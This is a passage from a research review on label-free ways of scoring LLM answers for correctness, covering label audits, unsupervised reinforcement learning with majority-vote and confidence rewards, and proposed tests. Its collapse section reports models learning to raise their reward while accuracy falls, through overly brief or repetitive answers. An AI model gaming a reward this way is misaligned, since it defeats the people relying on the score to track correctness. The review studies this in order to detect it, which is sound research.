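A method can reasonably be called label-free even if we audit it with labels. The audit doesn't change any answer's score, and it needs 300 labels even if the method later scores a million answers. CLUE used 20,000 labels to compute its averages. A trained classifier also needs an audit, so the label-free method keeps the advantage of skipping training.

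On the other hand, a user wants to decide which answers to accept, and that decision now depends on labels. If nobody can mark 300 answers because nobody knows which are right, the user cannot make that decision, though "label-free" seems to imply otherwise. Users whose method fails an audit will probably adjust the threshold and try again, and the method will then depend partly on labels. Users could also train a probe with the 300 labels, since the question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave robust results with as few as 160.

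"Label-free" therefore describes how a method computes its score, but deciding whether to trust that score still requires labels. The fairest comparison would give a label-free method and a trained classifier the same 300 labels. The label-free method could use all of them for its audit, while the classifier would have to divide them between training and audit.

### Survive being optimised

A score that tracks correctness may stop doing so when someone tries to raise it. Reinforcement learning tests this severely. A program samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is a label-free score, the model may learn to produce answers that score well without being right.

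#### Gains from training without labels

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement among a model's answers. It samples 64 answers to an unlabelled test question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) rewards confidence instead. Its method, Intuitor, measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the text.

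Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, mainly fine-tuned models on the models' own solutions that reached the right answer, without using rewards. In one experiment, they replaced the right answers with majority answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained the same model once with majority answers and once with true ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

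| Study | Model and test | Before | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | – |
| Zuo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models, MedQA and GSM8K | 62.5 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500, vote of 64 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 84.5 |

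Training without labels can improve a model. TTRL raised the accuracy of a reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. True labels did better where the two were compared, although Zhong and colleagues found only a small difference. Their average gain was 6.14 points with majority answers and 6.71 with true answers.

That comparison covers only one round of training, and labels had already helped to select the medical questions. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer the MedQA training questions and dropped those it got wrong. They drew the "unlabelled" questions from the rest, so these were probably easier than average and less likely to have a wrong majority answer.

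#### Why wrong majority answers can still help

At the start of TTRL's training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the majority answer, even when it was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward. But 92% is only about five points better than giving no reward to any answer, which would have been correct about 87% of the time because the model was right only 12.9% of the time. And whenever the majority answer was wrong, every rewarded answer was wrong.

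Wilson and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that wrong majority answers largely cancel out unless they have something in common. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many questions, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In a batch of 256 questions, errors that point in unrelated directions grow only 16-fold, while a signal that all the questions share grows 256-fold.

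They tested this by corrupting true labels and comparing the resulting update with the correct one, using a measure that is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave 1.01, which is within sampling error of 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on length gave 0.29. Using majority answers as labels gave 0.997, and using Intuitor's confidence reward gave 0.90.

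By this account, a label-free reward is most dangerous when errors are systematic, such as those that come from a widespread misconception. Confident errors that several models share may be systematic in this way.

#### Collapse

Gains from label-free training often don't last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, using majority answers in place of true labels. At first the model kept up with training on true labels, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five label-free rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

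The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short texts, so the model trained on that reward gave answers that were too brief. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or Intuitor's confidence measure declined more slowly.

He and colleagues explain the collapse by showing that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal update under their training objective changes it to

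$$p' = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + 1 - p}$$

where $a > 1$ depends on how strongly the objective holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Each update multiplies the odds by $a$. With $a = 2$, a majority answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, whether it is right or wrong. (Real training moves only part of the way at each step.) If this continues, the model gives a unanimous answer to every question. All vote shares are then 1, and agreement no longer contains any information about which answers are right.

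Other studies found similar failures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, mentions a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), both majority voting and confidence rewards collapsed when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on science questions. When a version of the model specialised in mathematics trained on mathematics problems, majority voting was stable, but the confidence reward still collapsed, after about 200 steps.

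The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. It attributes collapse to a direction of change that the problems share, and reports that removing this direction prevented collapse. This may fit with Wilson and colleagues' finding that, over nine training steps, errors from majority answers accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs were too short to show whether this accumulation leads to collapse.

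Outside information can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking answers with tools can overturn a popular wrong answer before its share of the vote grows. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

#### Designing the test

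Researchers would train a model on the score for at least 1,000 steps and use held-out labels to measure the score's AUROC along the way. The method passes only if the AUROC holds up, because the model's accuracy can rise for other reasons. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models have improved even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on single problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong still learned to solve two other problems. The test should therefore include a run with random rewards and a model from outside the Qwen family.

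It should also include a training run with true labels, because training on correct answers can also hurt performance. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on school mathematics with true answers scored 52.6% on medical questions after the first round and 41.3% after the third.

A version of the test without training takes less compute. For each question, the program picks the highest-scoring answer from sets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. If accuracy rises and then falls as the sets get larger, the method is giving its highest scores for something other than correctness.

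Using a score only to choose answers for review puts no such pressure on it, but the model's developer may already have applied that pressure during training. If training rewarded the model for being confident, low entropy will be a poorer sign of a right answer for everyone who later uses the model.

### Which tests researchers have run

The table shows how the main methods have done on these tests. "No" means the studies of that method don't include the test, and "mixed" means results varied widely. The last row covers trained probes, which use labels and are included for comparison.

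| Method | Settings fixed first | Answers to the same question | Confident errors alone | New domains and models | Calibration | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Direction only | Small average gain | Near chance | Mixed | No | Gains, then collapse |
| Stated confidence | Mostly | No | No | Mixed | Often overconfident | Only with true labels |
| Agreement between samples | Direction only | Voting helps | Near chance or below | Mixed | No | Gains, then collapse |
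| Cross-model perplexity | Direction only | No | No | Mixed | No | No |
| CoE | No | No | No | Reversed on one model | No | No |
| CoT-Kinetics | Unclear | No | No | Mixed | No | No |
| GeoR | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Consistent lead, according to its abstract | Unclear | Unclear |
| Movement between trace segments | No | Gain, with labelled thresholds | No | Good on three models | No | No |
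| Trained probes | Yes, in the broadest test | Mixed | Good within one dataset | Weak | Poor on new data | No |

The confident-error results compare these errors with all right answers, so even the tests in that column need repeating with only equally confident right answers. Many of the gaps would be easy to fill. Traces with known answers already exist for the hidden-state methods, and sampling more answers to the same benchmark questions would be enough to test these methods within questions and on confident errors.
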